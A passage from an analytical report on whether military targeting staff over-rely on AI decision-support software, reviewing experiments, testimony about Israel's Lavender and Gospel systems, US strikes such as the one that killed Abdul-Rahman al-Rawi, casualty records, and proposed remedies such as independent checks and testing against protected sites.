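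The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. The algorithm was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers counted 229 rejections. That would mean cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is implausible for people who did so well in practice. The count probably includes many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the published counts don't establish this because they appear to include cases where people agreed with the algorithm.

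The cadets' lower error rate is more convincing, but the reason for it is unclear. It may reflect better judgement about when to trust a machine, or greater skill at recognising aircraft. The researchers tried to adjust for skill using practice scores, but five rounds are too few to measure it well. A cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time in the long run would still score three or fewer out of five about a third of the time. The adjustment therefore probably removes only part of the difference in skill.

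Another difficulty is that the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person was still a beginner with AI, but they acknowledge that the cadets' greater experience of AI partly reflects those three years. The experiment therefore can't show how much West Point's training matters, though one that tested both groups in the same month could. The civilians also came from nine countries, and more of them were women.

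The cadets switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-founded confidence, and in ordinary life it would be. But the researchers had set the advisers' accuracy at random, so the one described as tested was no more accurate than the other. Cadets who resist a machine of doubtful quality may therefore still trust one because of an unfounded assurance that it is good.

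### Israeli personnel and the replica interface

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky came closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), with two experiments using the replica targeting system and 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The project was meant to test whether decision-makers defer more to intelligence from AI than from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

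Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, the second experiment supplied three pieces of source data with each scenario, and participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

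This is good evidence against the common fear that soldiers give a recommendation extra weight because a computer produced it. The study used a large military sample and a screen that resembled the real one. But the published accounts describe approval as the outcome and don't mention right or wrong answers. Without right and wrong answers, researchers can only measure a preference for one source over another, not count errors.

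Staff can trust software less than they trust human analysts and still trust it too much. Suppose software and analysts each propose 100 targets, and 20 in each set are really civilian buildings. Staff approve 60 of the software's targets and 70 of the analysts'. The lower approval rate for software looks like algorithm aversion, but if those 60 include 15 of the 20 civilian buildings, staff have approved three-quarters of the software's mistakes.

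Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias "in this context", and adds that a single study has clear limitations. Based on the available description, this means that participants showed no special deference to software, though they may still have missed its errors.

The result for fuller information also needs careful interpretation. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But approval rates alone can't show whether an explanation made people readier to approve sound recommendations, which helps the mission, or unsound ones, which endangers civilians. Source data can also be persuasive but incomplete. An officer may see three good reasons why the software nominated a building and have no way of knowing that a newer record, missing from the system, lists it as a school.

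### Australian cadets and software labels

An Australian experiment tested decisions that had right answers. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who approached the patrol. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips the person had a rifle or another gun, and in others a camera or a phone.

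Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and captions imitating the Athena AI vision software, and the researchers made some of these labels wrong. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on whether participants chose correctly.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes. If so, they often misjudged what they saw. For the clearer footage in one set of clips, the published estimates, read as an ordinary logistic model, imply that participants chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the person carried a rifle but only about 29 per cent when it was a camera. Most of them therefore shot someone who was holding a camera, a mistake that a correct label could have prevented. In this experiment, the soldiers' own misjudgement endangered civilians more than any trust they placed in the software.

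The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of the labels. For the same clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. Where the chance of a right decision is about one half, that result is compatible with correct labels raising or lowering it by roughly ten percentage points. The researchers had also warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. A gunner who sees labels in a dozen short clips also has no time to get used to them, whereas a drone crew might do so over months.

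### Random advice about killing

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites experiments by Holbrook and colleagues (2024) as an example of people trusting AI too much in decisions to kill. Participants made simulated decisions about whether to kill and then received advice from a robot. They reversed their decisions when the advice contradicted them, even though it was random.

Over-reliance is easy to see in these results because the robot's advice was random. A participant who deferred to it gave up real evidence, however weak, for advice that contained none. Participants did not know the advice was random, and it can be reasonable to defer to an adviser you believe is informed. The results therefore show how readily people accept a machine's apparent competence. They are less useful for predicting how often a crew would accept a mistake from a system that is usually right, because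 that crew would be worse off whenever it rejected good advice. The participants also were not soldiers trained to make these decisions.

### Trust among American officers

Lushenko measured attitudes rather than decisions. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which many future generals and admirals attend. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary military AI system and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, including the system's precision, its independence from human control, and the numbers of civilians it killed and soldiers it saved.

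Civilian deaths affected trust the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower for systems with the highest civilian toll than for those that killed no more than two civilians. Trust was 0.11 higher for the most precise systems than for the least precise, and 0.09 lower for fully autonomous systems than for those under shared human and machine control. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1.

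These answers reveal what officers care about, but the survey specified how many civilians would die, which no operator knows before a strike. Lushenko acknowledges that it did not reproduce the sleeplessness and anxiety of a crisis, and that some of the random combinations were unrealistic.

Another of his surveys, also from October 2023, gives a stronger reason not to equate distrust with caution. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) divided officers into five groups. Four each read about a different kind of AI-assisted warfare, and the fifth served as a baseline. Officers supported battlefield systems under machine oversight more than they trusted them. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to adopt such weapons because commanders believe that faster strikes will decide future wars. The war-college sample was not representative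 of the US military, but the results show that an officer can doubt a system and use it anyway. A low trust score in a survey is therefore poor evidence that someone will check a target in practice.

### Why the results differ

The word "aversion" covers two different findings. In the Israeli experiment, people approved fewer strikes when the information came from software than when it came from a human. At West Point, participants failed to switch to an algorithm's correct answer. Neither finding rules out automation bias, which depends on how people respond when the machine is wrong. The same army, or even the same officer, could show both tendencies.

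The tasks also gave people different amounts of independent evidence. The Australian cadets could watch the person on the screen, and the West Point cadets could compare an aircraft's wings with a guide, so both groups could check the software's answer. Staff who approve a building as a target from its coordinates may have only the system's own data, and would then need to find another source to challenge it. Experiments that show people the evidence on the screen probably underestimate how much they rely on software when that evidence is missing.

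The experiments weaken the case that time pressure explains over-reliance. In the rounds used to count errors, the West Point cadets and the civilians both had at most ten seconds, but the cadets followed wrong advice less often. None of the experiments reproduced the pressure of a long queue of targets. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. An officer may take much less care over the fortieth decision of the day than the fourth, and surveys with nine or ten short tasks would not detect the change.

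The stakes probably explain part of the Israeli result. Those participants saw an estimate of civilian harm, and they were most reluctant to trust software when the estimate was high. The cadets identifying aircraft saw no such estimate. But the deaths were hypothetical, and refusing a strike in a survey has no consequences. In a real operations room, refusal may let an enemy escape or bring a call from a superior. People may also take more care than usual when they know that researchers are studying their decisions. This is one possible reason the experiment looks so different from reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza.

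The samples also differ, though no pattern is clear. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing sergeants, mid-career officers and other services, since age and training may change the result. Their cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Nobody has yet given the same task, with known right answers, to cadets, experienced targeting staff and civilians in a single study.

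### Recommendations and missing warnings

In all the advice experiments, a message appears and the researchers observe whether people follow it. The experiments can therefore detect commission errors, but not the omission error of trusting a no-strike list that leaves out a clinic.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Even a second chance to answer in the rounds without advice would not have removed it, because the researchers told participants in those rounds that their team had been unable to reach them. Participants would therefore have known that nobody had checked, whereas someone who sees no warning from a working detector believes that it has checked and found nothing.

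The Australian clips without labels don't test omissions either, because they show what gunners do with the software switched off. The researchers would have needed software that labelled the buildings and vehicles in a scene but left out a person or a red cross.

Soldiers' wariness of recommendations might carry over to missing warnings. A soldier who thinks software is unreliable has a reason to check both what it reports and what it leaves out. If the Israeli participants had this general distrust, it would give civilians some protection even when a list is incomplete.

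A person has to respond to a recommendation to kill and may feel the weight of the decision, but an empty warning field requires no response. Blame may add to this difference, since Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. An officer who overrules a warning and hits a hospital has made a visible choice, while one who never discovered the hospital can say that the system showed nothing.

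The third and most troubling reason is that operators may not see the risk to civilians when a target is mislabeled. In both the Israeli experiment and Lushenko's survey on AI systems, people became warier when they saw that many civilians could die. But a school mislabeled as a military site may come with a low estimate of civilian harm.

The older gauge-monitoring experiments found many omission errors, but mostly among students. The experiments described here leave open whether soldiers over-rely on safeguards in military targeting software. It would be a mistake to cite the Israeli study as proof that they don't, or the robot experiment as proof that they do.

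### An experiment that would measure omissions

A first step would be to change the West Point test slightly, so that the algorithm warns participants only when it recognises a friendly aircraft and otherwise displays nothing. Some participants would use this algorithm and others would work alone. In a few rounds, the algorithm would miss a friendly aircraft that was recognisable from the picture. If participants with the algorithm called more of those aircraft hostile than participants without it, the difference would measure omission errors caused by the safeguard.

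A better test would use real targeting staff and realistic files. Each file would contain a proposed target, its database record and an old image. With some effort, participants could also open a newer image or search a second database. Most targets would be lawful, but a few would be clinics or schools that a careful person could identify from the extra sources. Researchers would randomly assign staff to four groups.

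| Group | What the staff have | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The files alone | How many protected sites people find unaided |
| 2 | The files and a no-strike check that marks most protected sites | Whether the check makes people search less |
| 3 | The same check, with the date of the last survey of each area | Whether a visible gap in the data makes people search more |
| 4 | The files alone, but staff believe that software has screened out old records | Whether belief in a safeguard is enough to reduce searching |

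The fourth group would be in the same position as some Central Command staff before the Minab strike, who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records. Afterwards the researchers would have to explain the deception.

The main measure would be how often staff approve a strike on a protected site that the no-strike check has missed, compared with how often the first group approves a strike on the same site. The computer should also record which sources participants open, to distinguish those who never looked at the evidence from those who misread it. Participants should lose credit for rejecting lawful targets, or they could get a perfect score by rejecting every target. The researchers should count mistakes at all the protected sites, including those the check marks correctly, because a safeguard can make people less careful and still save lives overall.

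Workload should vary as well, with some staff reviewing ten files a day and others 50. If omissions are more common among the busier staff, commanders could reduce them by slowing the pace. If they are just as common at ten files a day, lack of time is not the main cause.

Such an experiment need not be very large. If staff without the check approved strikes on 20 per cent of the hidden clinics and staff with it approved 35 per cent, the experiment would need about 140 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The Israeli team recruited seven times as many people in total. The calculation assumes that each person is shown only one clinic that the check has missed, late in the exercise. A second missed clinic would be less informative, because anyone who had discovered the first would know that the check could fail.

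## Testimony and strike records from recent wars

Nobody has run such an experiment. The evidence from real targeting consists mainly of officers' accounts to journalists and casualty records kept by armed forces and independent groups. Officers who served in the Gaza war described in detail how little they checked. The records cover thousands of incidents but hardly ever include what staff saw on their screens before approving a strike.

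### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel used two main systems to propose targets in Gaza. The Gospel marks buildings and other structures, while Lavender marks people. *‘Lavender’* (2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that developers trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, according to The Washington Post. Officers chose the score at which a person became a potential target, and at its peak the system marked 37,000 people.

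About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 per cent belonged to Hamas members. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. His estimate covers only this step, which was followed by a separate check of the expected civilian deaths.

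In the most common mistake B. described, a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Checking for a male voice could not catch this mistake because the voice on the phone was still male.

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. The air force often bombed the house at night, and three of the officers said it used only unguided bombs against junior members. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. B. recalled that the limit dropped to five after a week and later rose again.

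The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this account. In a statement to The Guardian, it called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that staff assess the expected civilian harm for each one.

The denial is least convincing about what the software does. +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli colonel described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Three people familiar with Israel's systems also told The Washington Post that Lavender gives people scores.

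Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the two accounts. They conflict less than they seem to, because the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. A Washington Post investigation drawing on more than a dozen people supports parts of both. Before the war, staff needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction. At the start of the war the army cut this to one, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked with none. Vetting a target from either system took from three minutes to five hours, so B.'s 20 seconds were not typical of every unit. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

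### Operators' trust and commanders' thresholds

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that commanders' choices mattered more than operators' trust, and the officers' testimony fits that view better than it fits the usual account of automation bias. People with automation bias typically believe the machine is right, but these officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong. One of them defended the practice by saying that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time and that the army was willing to accept the errors.

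Commanders also pressed for more targets. B. said that on days when too few people had a high enough score, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The 90 per cent figure came from one sample and may not hold when the threshold changes. In an invented example, 1,000 people score above 90, and 100 of them are not militants. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds another 1,000 people, of whom 300 are not militants. The overall error rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, even though the software and the officers' checks are the same.

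Even the original 10 per cent error rate depended on a loose definition of a militant. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A check that counts such people as correct matches will undercount errors.

The limits on civilian deaths probably mattered more than either the scores or the checks. Suppose the air force bombs 100 homes, killing five bystanders in each, and 10 of the targets are civilians whom Lavender misidentified. The strikes kill 510 civilians. If officers verified every identity perfectly, they would prevent 10 strikes and 60 of those deaths, but the other 450 civilians would still die next to correctly identified targets. A limit of four bystanders per strike would prevent all 100 strikes if the bystander estimates were accurate.

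The military has also come closest to confirming this part of the testimony. Reuters' *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises a New York Times finding that, immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. According to The Forward, the army told the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had kept to the law. A former legal adviser to the military told The Washington Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 had been one civilian for a high-level target. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, according to its *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*.

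Experts interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also blamed human decisions. But trust in the software played a part. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He also said his colleagues checked the machine's output for mistakes at first, but stopped as it kept "getting it right". Participants in laboratory experiments became less vigilant in much the same way.

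The testimony therefore supports attributing the deaths partly to over-reliance on the software but mostly to command policy. Commanders trusted a favourable sample enough to remove a check, then set thresholds and limits that would have led to many deaths even if officers had been attentive. The army as a whole checked less than the stakes warranted, but an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may have been following the protocol. This is compatible with the experiment in which Israeli personnel showed no special deference to software. However, officers who approved strikes on family homes have a motive to say that their orders left them little choice.

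Senior commanders may not have known when they were relying on software. A former senior official told The Washington Post that the reports they received did not distinguish algorithms' findings from those of human analysts. Commanders could therefore have given the software's output the confidence that experienced analysts had earned, though they could hardly have deferred to it because it came from a machine.

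### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three people at a US base in Jordan. In the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, a missile destroyed a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the night's targets. The US military eventually accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence.

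Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), from a joint investigation with The Independent, includes two statements from Central Command. In the first, a spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". In the second, the spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

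Airwars sees an apparent contradiction between the statements, but both could be true. If strike files do not record the use of AI, an investigator will find no indication of it in them, even if staff used it. The first statement would then be weak evidence that staff did not use AI.

Central Command also said that it had found no errors in the vetting or in the collateral damage estimate, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). That could also be true, because the published American method leaves out pedestrians whose presence staff cannot predict. Whether software or an analyst found the car matters little if it was a lawful target and al-Rawi happened to walk past, but it matters a great deal if the car was the wrong target.

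To show that staff relied too much on software, an investigator would need to know what it displayed, what confidence level it assigned, which other sources the staff opened, and how long they spent on them. The same information about proposals that staff rejected would also help. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that Central Command's answer implies it does not keep records that would let it trace the intelligence behind a strike.

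Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and reports that none of them examined the technology used in choosing the target. The fact that official findings don't mention over-reliance is therefore not evidence that it is rare. Without information about the technology, critics can't count al-Rawi as a victim of over-reliance, and no one can compare how often strikes harm civilians with and without the software. Staff could record some of this information by copying into the strike file the standard disclosure that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts on AI-generated intelligence products.

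### Ukrainian practice

One Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the Minab strike had exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare. Ukrainian manufacturers leave the final decision to an operator, but that doesn't show how long operators at the front look at the video or how often they reject a target the software has picked. People also made the final decision on each of Lavender's targets, which took B. 20 seconds.

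American software has also had trouble identifying targets in Ukraine. The United States gave Ukrainian forces a basic version of Maven to help them find Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Airwars reports that results have been mixed and that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder the system. A strike on a decoy wastes a weapon, but software that can mistake a decoy for a tank might also mistake a farmer's lorry for a military one.

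An operator with few drones has a selfish reason to look closely before using one, which could make crews at the front more careful than staff with an almost endless list of targets. This incentive protects civilians only when hitting them, like hitting a decoy, gains the unit nothing, so it does not protect a civilian beside a real tank. Investigating a suspected error would require the transmitted video, the software's label and a log of the operator's commands, because a drone that explodes on impact destroys any data stored on board.

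### Causes of harm in past strikes

Larry Lewis has done the most detailed work on why strikes harm civilians, in studies for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere. American forces in Afghanistan had misidentified the target in about half the cases where they harmed civilians, though they had assumed that they usually hit the right target and harmed people nearby.

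Misidentification took two main forms. Sometimes forces misread what they saw, as when a helicopter crew thought two people digging in a road were planting a bomb. The crew had no urgent need to fire, so it moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. In other cases forces correctly identified a fighter but later confused him with someone else. A drone might follow the right vehicle, lose it behind a building and pick up a similar one. Lewis and Ilachinski write that such swaps often happen because nobody critically examines the target again.

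The staff's failure to question identifications resembles complacency, but those identifications had usually been made earlier by other people. Over-reliance in targeting is older than targeting software. Software could make it worse by repeating an old identification under a new label, or reduce it by warning staff that the vehicle has changed.

When forces hit the right target but still harmed civilians, they usually had not expected to. The civilians were inside a building unseen, arrived after the damage estimate, or walked into view in the last seconds. Drone operators often zoom in just before firing, which hides anyone approaching from the side. In Afghanistan, crews learned to switch to a wider view before firing. An abort button would not have helped an operator whose view was too narrow to show civilians approaching.

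Lewis and Ilachinski did not classify incidents by how much anyone trusted a machine, and many took place before forces used AI to find targets. Their work can show which mistakes a safeguard needs to prevent, but not how often a safeguard has caused one. Like the accident investigations, it leaves out mistakes that someone caught in time.

### The Pentagon's figures for 2025

Official totals contain even less about causes. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three air strikes on Yemen in April. A strike on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 people, one near Saada killed 68 and one in Sanaa killed five. The Saada figures are uncertain because the report's text swaps the numbers of dead and injured in its table, though only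 the table matches the totals.

The Pentagon had counted two civilian deaths for 2024, according to Singh and Ali (2026). Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, puts the toll of the 2025 Yemen campaign at 208 killed and 341 injured. The difference between these figures may narrow, because the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen in February 2026.

For each of the three strikes, the Department of War gives the date, the place and the number of casualties, but no cause. A reader can't tell whether staff mistook a civilian site for a military one, underestimated the number of people present, or expected the deaths and accepted them. Under the department's instruction, one purpose of an assessment is to document the causes of harm, so the unpublished files may contain more. The investigators interviewed no witnesses and visited none of the sites, because the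 area was contested. The public account does not mention AI.

Official counts also probably miss some misidentifications. If staff mistake a man for a fighter and nobody corrects the error after his death, he is recorded as a fighter. Disputes over who counts as a civilian can involve large numbers of deaths. The Pentagon attributes no civilian deaths to its 2025 strikes on boats that it accuses of smuggling drugs, while NDTV reports that these strikes have killed more than 200 people since September 2025. Corrections can take years. The report for 2025 adds eight civilians killed in an operation in Iraq in January 2018.

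### More strikes with fewer errors

Better software can reduce the risk of each strike and still increase the number of civilians who die. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes and four hit the wrong target. New software halves the error rate to 2 per cent but lets the army carry out 1,000 strikes, of which 20 hit the wrong target. The army can truthfully say that its strikes are twice as accurate, even though it makes five times as many mistakes. To keep the number at four, the error rate would have to fall to 0.4 per cent.

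Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel existed, and that the system generated 100 a day once it was running. Sustained for a year, that rate would be a 730-fold increase. Armies don't strike every target they generate, but if they did, no realistic gain in accuracy would offset an increase of that size.

Shereshevsky considers the scale and speed of target production a deeper risk than automation bias, because it also applies to lawful strikes. If each correct strike kills one bystander on average, going from 100 to 1,000 strikes raises bystander deaths from 100 to 1,000, even if the software makes no mistakes. He presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would have destroyed much less without the software.

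Supporters of faster targeting reply that it shortens wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that the sooner Israel removes an enemy's capabilities, the fewer casualties there will be. This is possible in principle, and a fair comparison would have to count the deaths in the longer war that slower targeting might have caused. But the war in Gaza had already lasted 14 months when the newspaper published his remark.

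American strikes on Yemen show that the number of strikes is a poor guide to the number of civilians killed. The Pentagon carried out 930 strikes there between December 2023 and January 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Costs of War counts five civilian deaths from that campaign. The next campaign lasted 52 days and killed almost as many civilians as the previous 23 years of American military action in Yemen, according to an Airwars analysis reported by Middle East Eye. A single attack, on the fuel port of Ras Isa, caused more than half of the deaths that the Pentagon has confirmed from that campaign. Commanders' choice of targets can therefore affect the civilian toll more than the number of strikes or the error rate does.

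## Remedies for over-reliance and the evidence for them

Remedies for over-reliance, such as training courses and improved screens, aim to get staff to check a record, a recommendation or an empty search result before accepting it. They will not stop a commander from ordering an attack on a crowded port. Psychologists have tested some of these remedies in laboratories. Armed forces have adopted others without publishing results, and the main American programme to reduce civilian harm lost much of its staff before anyone measured its effect.

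| Remedy | How it should work | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training with failures | Operators see the system go wrong and learn to check it | Moderate, from laboratory experiments |
| Showing a record's age and source | Staff can tell which records need a closer look | Limited, because related experiments disagree |
| A required independent look | Another person, using another source, catches the first one's mistake | Strong in theory, little tested in targeting |
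| Slower tempo | Staff have time to check | Indirect |
| Tests that cover protected sites | Errors come to light before anyone depends on the software | Good for measuring software, unknown for changing how staff behave |
| AI that re-checks targets | Software flags old or contradictory records | No published results |

### Training and displays

In laboratory experiments, people who had seen an automated aid fail were more likely to check its later advice. Training may also be the best place for targeting staff to learn about omissions, because in war they seldom find out that a list of protected sites left out a clinic. An instructor can give the class an exercise file in which a clinic appears only in a newer photograph, let them approve the strike, and then show them the photograph they didn't open.

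The choice of failures in training matters because staff who practise only with wrong recommendations may learn to distrust recommendations but still trust an empty search result. Exercises also have to exaggerate how often errors occur, since no class will work through 1,000 files to encounter one error. Staff may become less alert after a few uneventful months at work, so armies would probably need to repeat the training.

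The US military has tried something similar. According to the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Joint Special Operations Command developed its own training on cognitive bias and included it in mission rehearsals and preparation for deployment. In 2023 the Army reopened a school for red teams, groups that challenge their own side's plans, partly to prevent mistaken identification of targets. The Inspector General established that the courses took place but did not establish whether the people who took them caught more errors.

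A better display would show when someone last confirmed what a building is for, and on what evidence. Experiments on related displays had mixed results. Showing a device's reliability alongside its answer helped, but warning people that a map was ten seconds out of date did not. A date on each record is more useful than a general warning because it shows which records are doubtful. The date doesn't show what is in the building now, so it should help most where staff can immediately open a newer image.

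The date on a record also has to be the date someone last examined the building. If a clerk corrects a spelling mistake in 2025, the record may look new although nobody has examined the building since 2013. If 700 of 1,000 records carry an age warning, staff will soon ignore it.

Words for certainty cause similar trouble, because one analyst's "probable" may be another's "possible". The American action plan on civilian harm required the Joint Staff to standardise these terms. The Joint Staff put common terms into its doctrine, but the Inspector General considered this inadequate, since doctrine is only advice and still doesn't state how certain staff must be before they attack. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never required that. Either way, a confidence level on a screen is of little use to an officer who doesn't know what level the rules require.

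### Two checks and one old record

How much a second review before approval helps depends almost entirely on where the second reviewer gets the information. Suppose staff have mistakenly proposed 1,000 protected sites as targets, and the first check misses 10 per cent of them.

| Second check | Its own miss rate | Sites that slip past both checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| Independent of the first | 10% | 10 |
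| Uses the same outdated records | 10% | At least 80 |
| Independent but careless | 50% | 50 |

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of sites and their errors are independent, both will miss the same site 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if eight of each reviewer's ten percentage points come from outdated records that both consult, they will both miss at least 8 per cent of sites. In this example, a careless second reviewer who uses a different source helps more than a careful one who uses the same records.

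Reviewers may also be less careful when they know a colleague will check too. Independent checks can make up for much of this. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors instead of 10, together they miss 9 per cent, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer. Checks that share a record have a much smaller margin, since the second one removed only 20 of the 100 errors even when reviewers were careful.

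An independent reviewer therefore needs a separate source, such as a recent commercial image or a public map, and should write down a judgement before seeing the first judgement. Adding people is not enough. On the *Vincennes*, three sailors supported a false report that may have come from one person. A red team that reads the same database has the same weakness. Units may have to work out some of this detail themselves. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, has published five draft procedures for AI targeting at unit level because the official ones have not yet appeared.

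The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from arithmetic and accident reports. An experiment that gave half the second reviewers the original file and the other half a separate source could resolve much of the uncertainty.

### Slower tempo and a rule for stopping

Checking each of 1,000 targets independently for 30 minutes takes 500 hours, or 50 people working for ten hours. An army that wants to strike 1,000 targets a day has to find those people, check only the doubtful records, or strike fewer targets.

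There is only indirect evidence that slowing the pace of strikes reduces over-reliance. In laboratory studies, people check automated systems less when they have competing tasks, but automation bias also occurs when they have only one task. It is more certain that fewer strikes a day would mean fewer chances for an undetected error to kill someone.

Commanders who strike quickly can argue that delay lets the enemy move or fire its missiles. The Iran war only weakly supports this argument. O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the first day's thousand strikes. That doesn't prove a slower campaign would have gone better, but it makes it harder to justify weaker checks by promising a short war.

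A related proposal would require forces to pause after grave civilian harm. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, criticizes the lack of an American rule requiring such a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting. A pause would let staff look for the same fault elsewhere. If one building's label was years out of date because an analyst's correction never reached the main database, other corrections may also have failed to reach it.

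A complete halt would disrupt military operations, and an enemy could try to cause one with false reports of civilian deaths. A narrower rule might suspend attacks only on targets that share the suspected fault, such as every building whose use nobody has confirmed since 2019. Commanders could continue with the rest while analysts checked the suspect records.

### Tests that cover protected sites

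Testing can show whether software recognises hospitals only if the test includes them. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of marked hospitals, testers need about 300 varied images without a single miss (0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05). Good performance by day is weak evidence of good performance at night, so testing ten combinations of light, weather and viewing angle would require about 3,000 images, and schools would need their own set.

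Testers should also check whether the software finds outdated labels, since even an accurate image detector won't help if the software never compares the image with the database record. They could plant outdated entries in a copy of the database and count how many the software finds. Such a test would have shown before the war whether Maven did what some people at Central Command reportedly expected of it.

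To find out how much less carefully staff check targets when they have the software, testers have to give it to a targeting team and measure how many protected sites the team approves for attack with and without it. Even a thorough test of the software alone can't show this. Once the software is in use, testers could repeat the test by mixing files with known errors into the daily work, as long as nobody could launch a strike from such a file. This would also show staff what a missed site looks like, which real operations rarely do.

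### What changed in Maven after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more open-source information about civilian activity and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

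The open-source information is the most promising of these changes because sources such as a school's website or a street map are independent of the official database. Software that only rereads that database would share its errors. The weakest point is the step after a warning, because Maven can't correct the authoritative databases and somebody still has to get the correction into them. If a flag stayed in Maven, it would do as little good as the analyst's 2019 note on the Minab site, and staff who searched the no-strike list without using Maven would still find no school.

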